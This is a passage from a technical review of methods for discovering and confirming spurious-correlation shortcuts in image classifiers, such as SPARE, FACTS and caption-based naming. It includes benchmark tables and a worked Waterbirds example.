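where C is the number of classes, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. This number can be almost zero while a class still has clear clusters, because clustering within a class ignores the distances to other classes. If every distance within the class shrinks by a factor of 100, the silhouette scores don't change, and k-means has the same best solution.

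In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether the remaining variation is structured. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The embeddings collapsed into five groups, but each group still contained two smaller ones, which were visible even after 1,000 epochs. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, split each pair with k-means, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels.

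They also found that during training, the embeddings first grouped by the ten original classes, and the effect of the five labels appeared later. This order favours early clustering.

This was an easy test, since the two halves of each pair were the same size and usually looked very different. With the natural broad classes of CIFAR-100, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Nguyen and Kornblith found much the same with similar subclasses. The fine structure also appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu did not test whether a group as rare as the waterbirds on land would stay distinct.

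There is some evidence that a network's embeddings can still group images by shortcut when its training accuracy is high. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, plotted the training embeddings of networks with nearly 99% training accuracy. In a ResNet-18, the images in each Waterbirds class still grouped by background, and the images of benign skin lesions grouped by whether they contained a coloured patch. In a vision transformer, images with the same cue lay close together even when their classes differed. However, this evidence comes from looking at t-SNE plots, which can exaggerate the separation between groups.

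Collapse may also be uncommon on the usual benchmarks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that it did not seem to occur within the standard number of epochs on any of four datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They had expected it to explain why retraining the final layer helps rare groups. Clustering held-out images is another way to avoid collapse, since *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 whose training embeddings had collapsed did not show the same collapse on test images. Memorisation is therefore probably a stronger reason than collapse to use a less fully trained network for clustering.

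### Which layers encode the shortcut

The cue may also be easier to see in some layers than in others. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on data with a spurious correlation and the others on clean data, where the cue does not predict the class, then measured errors on clean test images. A ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% with all blocks trained on clean Waterbirds images, and 18.2% with all blocks trained on images with the correlation.

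They measured two shares of these extra errors. "Encoding" is the share that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones learn from data with the correlation. "Forgetting" is the share that remains when the early blocks learn from data with the correlation and the later ones learn from clean data. The table shows how much each block of a ResNet-18 adds to these shares, in percent. Block 6 is the final linear layer.

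| Cue | Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on CIFAR-10 | Encoding | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| | Forgetting | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Background in Waterbirds | Encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| | Forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Gender in CelebA | Encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
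| | Forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Networks encode the spurious cues over several blocks, and they encode the watermark earlier than gender, which is a more complex cue. Forgetting occurs mostly near the end of the network. On Waterbirds, training only the final layer on clean data would remove 67% of the extra errors. This fits the earlier evidence that such networks still have useful features of the birds.

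The pattern also varied with the architecture, so no single intermediate layer is likely to suit every cue and network. Anyone using SpRAy has the same difficulty choosing a layer. SPARE and FACTS mostly avoid this choice by clustering the network's final outputs, which combine the effects of all the layers.

### SPARE: clustering after the first epochs

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, based SPARE on an analysis of a two-layer network trained with squared error. Each image is the sum of a core feature v_c, which defines its class, a spurious feature v_s, and noise. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. If n is the number of images, n_c the number in class c, and n_c,s the number in class c with the spurious feature s, the contributions to the output in favour of class c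 grow with time t roughly as

core: t‖v_c‖² · n_c/n

spurious: t‖v_s‖² · (n_c,s − n_c′,s)/n

where c′ is the other class, and constants common to both lines are left out.

Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds, with 950 of each on the matching background, and that the background's vector is twice as long as the bird's. The bird contributes 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. Water contributes 4 × (950 − 50)/2,000 = 1.8 towards "waterbird", and land contributes −1.8, so the output is 2.3 for a waterbird on water and −1.3 for one on land. If the vectors were equally long, the outputs would be 0.95 and 0.05, and the two groups would still be separable as long as the noise was small.

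Yang, Gan and colleagues also analysed this nearly linear model at convergence. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as the standard deviation of its noise divided by the length of its vector. For images in the majority groups, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × (spurious ratio / core ratio) to the model's output. If the spurious feature's ratio is 0.1 and the core feature's is 1, this limit is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. The model can therefore make little use of a noisy core feature when a less noisy spurious feature is available, even though the core feature defines the class better.

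In practice, SPARE has four steps:

1. Train the network normally for a few epochs.
2. Cluster the outputs for each class separately with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.
3. Give each image the weight 1/(size of its cluster), raised to a power of 1, 2 or 3. The power is higher when the silhouette score is below 0.9.
4. Train the network again, sampling images in proportion to their weights.

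CelebA was an exception to the second step. There, clustering the embeddings gave better results than clustering the outputs.

The theory implies only that the right moment to cluster comes early in training. For the benchmarks, the researchers clustered labelled validation images after the first and second epochs and compared the clusters with the true groups. They chose the epoch that gave the best recall for the worst-recovered group, which was the first for CelebA and the second for the other benchmarks. This search requires labels for the cue, which someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

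The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent after retraining. In this version of C-MNIST, each of the five classes contains two digits, and 99.5% of the images in a class have the same colour. "True groups" refers to training that minimises the highest loss among the labelled groups.

| Dataset | Standard training | GEORGE | SPARE | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-MNIST | 0.0 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
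| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 76.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 54.9 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 35.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 |

As with ExMap, a better result than with the true groups must partly reflect the retraining method. For a fairer comparison on Waterbirds, Yang, Gan and colleagues applied GEORGE's retraining method to SPARE's clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 87.6%, 11.4 points higher than with GEORGE's own clusters. On CelebA, they also measured the makeup of the groups directly. SPARE's groups were most strongly associated with gender, while those of two methods that focus on misclassified images mainly followed hair colour, which is the label itself.

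### Green leaves and insects

The better test of discovery used Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones and has no cue labels. Yang, Gan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and inspected its clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. (Their supplement adds that they tuned the epoch by the average test accuracy of the retrained network, but that SPARE was not very sensitive to the choice.)

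They began with the clusters with the largest share of images misclassified as a single other class, and found that the network had labelled many frogs as insects. So they looked at the insect clusters. After eight epochs, one of the two consisted largely of insects on green leaves. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on the leaves, and still did at the end of normal training.

To check the clusters, the researchers labelled the backgrounds of the insects and frogs by hand. SPARE recovered 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE. Retraining raised accuracy on the rare group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, but on the rare group of insects only from 91.7% to 92.9%.

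The cluster that reveals the cue had an accuracy of 100%, so a search for low-accuracy clusters would have discarded it. But every class in Restricted ImageNet split in a similar way:

| Class | First cluster | Accuracy | Second cluster | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 18,974 images | 100% | 7,026 images | 36% |
| Frog | 1,578 images | 100% | 2,322 images | 11% |
| Cat | 3,236 images | 100% | 3,264 images | 9% |
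| Dog | 130,541 images | 100% | 17,332 images | 64% |

Clustering the outputs of a half-trained network tends to separate the images it already classifies confidently from the rest. A shortcut can cause this split, but some cats may also be harder to recognise than others. The insect clusters were informative because the images in one of them shared a visible cue that the heatmaps also highlighted.

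### FACTS: amplifying the correlation

FACTS, by Yenamandra and colleagues, does not depend on stopping at the right epoch in the same way. Its name stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice". To amplify the correlation, it trains a network with weights W to minimise

E[loss(h_W(x), y)] + λ‖W‖²

where h_W(x) is the network's output for image x, y is the label, and E is the average over batches that contain each class equally often. The second term, called weight decay, penalises large weights. With a large λ, the network has to settle for a simple rule, and if the cue is easier to learn than the class, that rule should use the cue. The balanced batches are needed because such a restricted network could otherwise predict the largest class for everything.

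Too little weight decay allows the network to fit the exceptions, and too much prevents it from learning anything. FACTS therefore tries several values of λ. For each, it keeps the network from the point in training with the highest training accuracy and computes

σ(λ) = (1/|Y|) Σ_c Var[p(y | x)], with the variance taken over the images in class c

where |Y| is the number of classes and p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives the correct label. It then selects the λ with the largest σ(λ).

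Suppose a class has 95 aligned images and 5 exceptions. A network that relies on the cue might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the aligned images and 0.1 for the exceptions, so the variance across the class would be 0.030. A network that had memorised the class would give about 0.99 for all 100 images, and a network that had learned nothing would give 0.5 for all of them if there were two equally common classes. The variance would be close to zero in both cases.

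The rule needs no cue labels, and it worked well on NICO++, the photographs of six classes in six contexts. In the version with a 95% correlation, the variance at λ = 1 was more than twice that at any other setting. The network at λ = 1 was also the best at ranking the exceptions ahead of the other images. The difference in training accuracy between aligned and conflicting images was 0.23 for the amplified network and 0.001 after standard training.

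Yenamandra and colleagues measured the ranking by average precision, which is the proportion of exceptions among the images ranked so far, averaged over the positions where an exception appears. If a class has two exceptions, ranked first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Ranking images by the amplified network's probability for the correct label scored 0.31, compared with 0.14 for a network with standard training, 0.20 for Jain and colleagues' failure directions, and 0.06 for a random order. Amplification made the exceptions much easier to find, but many ordinary images still ranked above them.

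### Separating different kinds of exception

A ranking does not distinguish birds in water from birds at sunset, so FACTS next fits a separate mixture model to the validation images of each class. For image i, let zᵢ be its CLIP embedding and bᵢ the amplified network's scores for all the classes. The model has 36 slices per class, each with a share of the images and a Gaussian distribution for z and another for b. FACTS adjusts them to maximise

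Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(bᵢ | Sⱼ)^α

The CLIP term favours slices whose images look alike, and the other term favours slices whose images the amplified network treats alike. The formula resembles Domino's, with α in place of γ. However, Domino fits one mixture to all classes together and uses only the predicted label from a normally trained network.

The table gives precision at 10.

| Dataset | Domino | FACTS |
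|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% correlation | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% correlation | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% correlation | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Domino already scored close to the maximum on the two easier datasets. On NICO++, FACTS improved on Domino by a large margin and did slightly better as the correlation became stronger, presumably because the amplified network had a clearer cue to learn.

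To find out which part of the mixture was responsible, Yenamandra and colleagues removed or replaced its terms on the version with a 95% correlation:

| Information in the mixture | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 0.26 |
| CLIP only | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted label | 0.38 |
| All class scores only | 0.58 |
| CLIP and all class scores | 0.62 |

Most of the benefit comes from the amplified network's full set of scores. In NICO++, every context is the usual one for some class, so a network that relies on context will tend to give a bird in water a high score for the class usually found in water. Its six scores therefore nearly identify the six contexts. They would be less useful for identifying exceptions that merely lack a cue, such as X-rays without a chest drain, or several contexts that are unrelated to any class.

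The slices for birds, which usually appear on grass, are easy to interpret. Yenamandra and colleagues named them using keywords from automatic captions.

| Slice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Birds in water | 21% |
| Birds at sunset | 22% |
| Birds among trees | 33% |
| Birds on grass | 100% |

The same cue appears to explain all three low accuracies, which is much clearer from the slices side by side than it would be from a single group of misclassified birds.

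Even so, FACTS missed most of the images in a typical group. Yenamandra and colleagues took as many top-ranked images from the best-matching slice as the true group contained, and these included 34% of the group on average, compared with 15% for Domino. With 36 slices per class, one kind of exception can easily be split across several slices.

Amplification also changes the network under study. If an amplified network relies on grass, grass is clearly available as a shortcut in the dataset, but a network with ordinary weight decay may use it less. In NICO++, ordinary networks depended on context, since they were less accurate on conflicting validation images and the gap widened as the correlation strengthened. For a new dataset, someone would have to check the ordinary network separately.

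### When the assumptions fail

In FACTS, Yenamandra and colleagues assume that a spurious cue is easier to learn than the class. SPARE similarly needs a cue that is either strong and much more common in one class, or less noisy than the core feature. These conditions are plausible for simple cues such as water behind a bird or a patch of colour, but less so for a complex cue such as gender. Delzer and Bender's network relied less on gender than on most of their simpler cues, although both SPARE and FACTS did well with pretrained networks on CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue.

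If the class is easier to learn than the shortcut, stopping training early or restricting the weights will emphasise the class instead. The network may then classify most exceptions to the shortcut correctly, and the images it gets wrong may be blurred, badly lit or mislabelled. FACTS's variance formula cannot distinguish these images from exceptions to the shortcut, because any group of difficult images increases the variance within a class.

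FACTS also assumes that each image has at most one spurious cue. Ordinary photographs often have more, since a bird can be in water at sunset. Such an image fits two of the slices above, and the mixture model has to split it between them or give the combination its own slice. If one cue is much easier to learn than the other, the amplified network may rely on it alone and reveal little about the second.

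SPARE's theory also assumes that each image has a single spurious feature, but the method handled the two cues in UrbanCars. After retraining with its clusters, accuracy on cars with both an unusual background and an unusual object was 8.9 points below the average. For JTT, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, the gap was at least 40.1 points. JTT also tended to reduce reliance on one cue while increasing reliance on the other. But the two cues in UrbanCars were about equally common, and both were visible objects or scenes, so SPARE's result may not extend to a strong cue that hides a weak one.

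## Confirming that a cluster reveals a shortcut

SPARE's insects on green leaves and FACTS's birds on grass look like obvious shortcuts, but a cluster only shows that some images resemble one another by the chosen measure. Turning it into a supported claim about the classifier takes four more steps:

1. Name what the images share. Compare them with images of the same class outside the cluster, since a trait of the whole class cannot explain why these images form a group.
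2. Count the trait inside and outside the cluster. Then measure accuracy on all images of the class that have the trait, wherever they fall.
3. Count the trait in the other classes. It can help to predict the label only if its frequency differs between classes.
4. Change the trait in individual images, leave everything else alone, and measure how the prediction changes.

The first three steps can establish a correlation. Only the fourth shows that the classifier uses it.

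### What people infer from a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often people draw the right conclusion from looking at a slice. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in MS COCO photographs and chose five of them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot (another method that clusters embeddings using information about errors), and four from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random.

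Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 of the 60 slices. For each slice, the student saw 20 images with the network's errors marked and described a group on which the network seemed to do badly. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 descriptions.

The researchers then checked the descriptions against a new sample of images. They ranked images of the object by CLIP similarity to the description and picked out up to 40 that actually matched it. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 points lower than on typical images of the object. They found the required 15 or more matching images for 136 descriptions, of which 70 (51%) were correct.

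| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both methods produced significantly more matching images than the random errors did, but only Domino produced a significantly larger share of correct descriptions.

Slices whose images clearly belonged together were no better a guide to the network's weaknesses than slices in general. Among Domino and PlaneSpot slices where at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the methods select for errors. Suppose a network detects 70% of all trains and also 70% of the 200 trains photographed at night. It misses 60 of the night trains, and a search for errors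 could easily return 20 of those. People would describe the slice as "trains at night" and wrongly conclude that the network is worse at detecting trains at night. The second step therefore measures accuracy on all images with the trait.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%.

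Even a correct description in this study shows where the network fails but not why. For one slice, all three students wrote "broccoli on pizza" or something equivalent. A network might miss such broccoli because it has learned to associate broccoli with other surroundings, or because the pieces are small and half covered in cheese.

### Naming the shared trait from captions

Captioning models can do some of the describing. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced Bias-to-Text, which captions the misclassified images of a class and extracts up to 20 common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword a:

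s(a) = sim(a, wrong) − sim(a, correct)

where sim is the average similarity between the keyword's embedding and the embeddings of the misclassified or correctly classified images. A word such as "bird" suits both sets about equally and scores near zero. The same subtraction would work for any cluster, with the cluster in place of the misclassified images and the rest of the class in place of the correct ones.

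The table shows some of the keywords for Waterbirds, with the classifier's accuracy on the corresponding images. The classifier's overall accuracy was 75.6% on waterbirds and 89.9% on landbirds.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | forest | 2.12 | 61.5 |
| Waterbird | branch | 1.20 | 35.7 |
| Waterbird | species | −0.05 | 74.2 |
| Waterbird | large bird | −1.05 | 50.0 |
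| Landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4 |
| Landbird | beach | 2.83 | 74.7 |
| Landbird | pond | −0.47 | 87.0 |

Keywords with high scores mostly have low accuracy. "Large bird" is an exception, but some of these accuracies are probably based on very few images, since two other waterbird keywords have an accuracy of exactly 0%.

The keywords describe exceptions to the shortcut, so a user has to infer the shortcut from them. "Forest" among misclassified waterbirds suggests that the classifier relies on water, and "man" among misclassified blond people suggests that it links blond hair with women, or links men with other hair colours. Captions are little help when nothing visible replaces the missing cue, as when a chest drain is absent.

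A high score can also come from label errors rather than a shortcut. On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" came up for ants that CLIP had classified as bees, which looks like a learned association between flowers and bees. But the keyword "bee" came up for images of bees that were mislabelled as flies.

Captions cover the whole image, including parts the classifier ignores. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a Grad-CAM heatmap and keeps only the pixels above a threshold, so that the captioning model, or CLIP, receives just the region the classifier relied on. Precision at 10 for Bias-to-Text rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. On the three versions of NICO++, it rose by 4 to 6 points for FACTS and by at most 1.4 points for Domino. The improvement is modest and depends on the heatmap being right. Marani and colleagues also point out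 that the method will not detect cues without a location, such as a difference in overall brightness between scanners.

### Scoring a named trait

Once a trait has a name, the second step can use all the images of the class instead of only the misclassified ones. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, caption the whole training set, keep the nouns and adjectives that occur at least ten times, and give each pair of class c and attribute a a spuriousness score:

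γ(a, c) = tanh |log(M₁ / M₀)|

M₁ and M₀ are the classifier's accuracies on images of class c with and without the attribute, respectively. The score is 0 when the two accuracies are equal and approaches 1 as they diverge. If a classifier correctly classifies 96.3% of waterbirds on water and 57.0% of those on land, M₁/M₀ is 1.69 and the score is 0.48. The score is also defined as 0 if every image of the class has the attribute or none does, because there is then only one accuracy to measure.

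Because the score uses an absolute value, an attribute scores high whether it raises or lowers accuracy. "Pool" ranked first for landbirds because the classifier tends to label landbirds near a pool as waterbirds. The score can therefore detect cues that the classifier learned for another class, but a user has to compare M₁ and M₀ to see the direction of the effect.

The ten highest-scoring attributes for landbirds included "boat", "pond", "beach" and "water". Those for waterbirds included "forest", "tree" and "branch", but also "front", "middle" and "photo", which are hardly cues. The formula doesn't account for how many images each accuracy is based on, so a rare word can score high by chance. Zheng and colleagues also compute the score on training images, where memorised exceptions would push it towards zero, so held-out images are safer for checking a cluster.

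A high score is only a correlation. If partly hidden birds are harder to recognise, "hidden" will score high even in a classifier with no shortcut.

### Starting from a description of the task

Bias-to-Text needs labelled images to know which predictions are wrong, and someone who has downloaded a classifier may have none. *Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà et al., 2025) starts from a written description of the task and the names of the classes. A language model proposes attributes that might matter for each class and the values each attribute can take. For birdhouses, one attribute was shape, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model then writes a caption for each value, and a search retrieves 20 images per caption, either from the web or from a collection of 12 million captioned pictures. The bias score of a value is the classifier's accuracy on its images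 minus its average accuracy on the images for the other values. If the classifier's accuracies were 90%, 80% and 40% for the three shapes, spherical birdhouses would score 0.40 − 0.85 = −0.45.

The researchers compared the results with known accuracy differences on CelebA and ImageNet-X. On CelebA, web search found 12.3% of these differences with the right sign and 6.9% with the wrong sign, against 4.5% and 3.1% for Bias-to-Text. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-X, the best figures were 11.2% with the right sign and 11.3% with the wrong sign, so the sign was right only about half the time.

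One reason for this is that a bias counted as present if its score passed 0.05, and with 20 images per caption, a single image changes the accuracy by that much. Another is that the search returns some wrong images. When Guimard and colleagues used CLIP to look for combinations of attributes in CelebA, little more than 40% of even the top results were right. The totals are also low partly because proposed biases were matched strictly by wording to annotated ones, so some unmatched proposals may be real. Classifier-to-Bias can therefore suggest possible biases when there is no data, but each one still needs to be tested.

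The birdhouses also show that any score based on accuracy can flag a cluster that doesn't involve a spurious cue. One vision transformer did worse on spherical birdhouses, but these are a kind of birdhouse, and their shape is not a spurious cue.

### When the naming model supplies the association

A captioning model learns which things usually appear together, so its captions may include things that are not in the picture. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a wardrobe in a dark room in Tanzania was captioned "the cave is full of surprises", and "cave" became a keyword for wardrobes. The classifier had failed on the image, but adding caves to photographs of wardrobes would test the wrong thing. "Surfer" and "surfboard" appeared as attributes of landbirds. Some of the beach scenes may contain surfers, but a captioning model could also add them because surfers are common in the beach photographs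 it was trained on.

The captions can be useless for images other than everyday photographs. Kim and colleagues got captions such as "broken nose" for chest X-rays. Zheng and colleagues describe a lemon on a tree that was captioned as a yellow bird. They argue that such errors matter little for retraining, because an odd word can still pick out a consistent group of images. The errors matter a great deal, however, when the captions are used to name a cue.

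Language models that propose cues have a related problem, because they suggest what people have already written about. They are likely to propose snow for huskies, but not blue padding at the edge of aeroplane photographs.

The evidence can also be circular, because Domino and FACTS cluster images by their CLIP embeddings, and CLIP is then often used to choose or score the words that describe the clusters. If CLIP places gulls near beaches whether or not a beach is visible, both the cluster and its name will reflect that association. Using several captioning models helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all five produced "man", "forest" and "beach", while only one produced "lake". But models trained on similar web data may share the same biases. A better check is to mix random images from the cluster with random images from the rest of the class, and have a person label the trait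 without knowing which group each image came from.

### Changing the cue

For the fourth step, researchers edit images in pairs. If x′ᵢ is image xᵢ with the cue added, the cue's effect on class c is

effect = (1/n) Σ [p(c | x′ᵢ) − p(c | xᵢ)]

where p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. The three usual edits answer different questions:

- **Remove the cue from images of its own class.** A large drop shows that the classifier needed the cue for these images. A small one may mean only that the object, or a second cue, was enough.
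- **Insert the cue into images of another class.** If the prediction moves to the cue's class, the cue can compete with the real object.
- **Swap the background.** This suits cues such as water or forest, which cannot be cut out like a watermark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the first two tests on the copyright tag in horse photographs. Testing images that show the cue without any object, as in Spurious ImageNet, is a variant of the second.

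Every edit changes more than the cue. A pasted bird has unnatural edges, and a blanked-out watermark leaves a grey rectangle that may affect the classifier's output. The comparison therefore needs a control edit that disturbs the image equally but keeps the cue, such as pasting the bird onto a second background of the same kind.

Whether a test reveals a shortcut can depend on whether it removes the suspected feature or inserts it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) used three CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, ships and automobiles) and put a coloured patch in the lower right corner of some of the dog images. They trained a small network from scratch for each of 17 proportions of patched dogs, from 0% to 100%, then measured accuracy on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

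Both accuracies fell as the patch became more common, but at very different rates. The network soon began to classify patched ships as dogs, but it kept recognising unpatched dogs until nearly all the training dogs had the patch. This makes sense because the network still has to learn what dogs look like as long as many training dogs lack the patch. No training ship had the patch, so the network had no examples from which to learn to ignore it on ships.

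As with Hinns and Martens's watermarked zebras, the shortcut could be well established while accuracy was still high on the exceptions within the shortcut's own class. The experiment used one small network and an unusually simple cue, so the accuracies may fall at different proportions on other data.

Bacha and George also studied a case where the misclassified image lacks the cue. They put a red square on training images of sheep but not of cows, and the network then often mistook unmarked sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such an image, which did not explain the error. So they searched for the training images that most influenced the prediction, measured by how closely the gradients of the two images' losses aligned, and calculated which pixels that influence depended on. The most influential image was a marked sheep, and the pixels were mainly those of the square. Someone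 who cannot tell what a low-accuracy cluster lacks could use this method to find a candidate cue, then paste it into the cluster's images and see whether the errors disappear.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. They can still run if one of their patches, called tokens, is missing, so nothing has to fill the gap. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, split each image into 196 tokens and leave out one at a time. The influence of a token is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct class. They then compare the tokens outside the object's bounding box, a rectangle that annotators drew around the object, with those inside it:

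A-TSI = average influence outside / average influence inside

M-TSI = largest influence outside / largest influence inside

A token spuriosity index (TSI) above 1 means that the tokens outside the box mattered more than those inside. Suppose four tokens inside the box have influences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, and of ten tokens outside, one covering a watermark has 0.15 and the others 0. The average influence is 0.015 outside the box and 0.05 inside, so A-TSI, the ratio of the averages, is only 0.3. M-TSI, the ratio of the maximums, is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. M-TSI is the better measure for a small, strong cue, and in ImageNet it picked out images where the influential tokens lay on a watermark.

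Kang and colleagues applied the method to three transformers with the same architecture, one trained with labels and two, DINO and MAE, that learned their features without labels. On images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On images that at least one of them misclassified, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. But much of this increase comes from small objects. For objects covering more than 80 tokens, the network trained with labels had a lower M-TSI on the misclassified images than on the others.

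The classes with the highest values show that influence outside the box need not mean a shortcut. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest values for all three networks. A ping-pong ball may fill a single token, so the network has little to use except the table and the players. In the class "rapeseed", some boxes enclose a few plants and others the whole field, which affects the value. The method could also miss a real cue, because leaving out one token of water behind a duck changes little if fifty others still show water. Testing a suspected background would require removing all of its tokens together.

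### One cluster, three readings

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds and gets 94% of 1,000 held-out waterbirds right. One cluster of 200 waterbirds has an accuracy of 98%, so a search for errors would skip it. The captions of its images often mention seagulls, beaches and surfers. A person who doesn't know which images are in the cluster labels all three traits, also for 1,000 landbirds:

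| Trait | In the cluster (200) | Other waterbirds (800) | Landbirds (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 170 | 30 | 0 |
| Beach | 180 | 40 | 10 |
| Surfer | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The surfers were mostly errors by the captioning model. Gulls and beaches are both far more common in the cluster, and both are correlated with the label, since gulls are waterbirds and 22% of waterbirds but only 1% of landbirds are on a beach. Three explanations are possible. The cluster may be a real subtype, gulls, which the classifier recognises easily. The beach may make the embeddings similar without affecting the prediction. Or the classifier may be using the beach as a shortcut to predict "waterbird".

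Counting cannot separate these readings, because most of the gulls are on beaches. So the researcher cuts out 100 gulls, 100 ducks and 100 landbirds, and pastes each bird onto a beach and onto a lawn, a background that is equally common in both classes. For each picture, the researcher records the prediction and whether the embedding falls in the cluster. The readings lead to different expectations:

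| Edit | Real subtype | Harmless context | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls from beach to lawn | Stay in the cluster, same answers | Leave the cluster, same answers | Called waterbirds less often |
| Ducks from lawn to beach | Stay outside, same answers | Join the cluster, same answers | Called waterbirds more often |
| Landbirds from lawn to beach | Same answers | Same answers | Called waterbirds more often |

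Suppose most of the gulls leave the cluster on a lawn and most of the ducks join it on a beach. The cluster then follows the beach, which rules out the first reading as an explanation of the grouping. The numbers of birds called waterbirds decide between the other two:

| Birds | On a lawn | On a beach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gulls | 95 | 98 |
| 100 ducks | 88 | 95 |
| 100 landbirds | 6 | 31 |

The beach is a shortcut. Among the landbirds, 27 change to "waterbird" on the beach and 2 change the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance. Moving the same landbirds from one lawn to another changes the total by only one, so the pasting is not responsible either. A test on the gulls alone would have shown a difference of three birds, and the context would probably have seemed harmless.

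How much the shortcut matters depends on where people use the classifier. Only 10 of the 1,000 landbirds were on a beach, so in similar data the shortcut would cause two or three extra errors per 1,000 landbirds. In a coastal survey where half the landbirds are on beaches, it would cause about 125 per 1,000.
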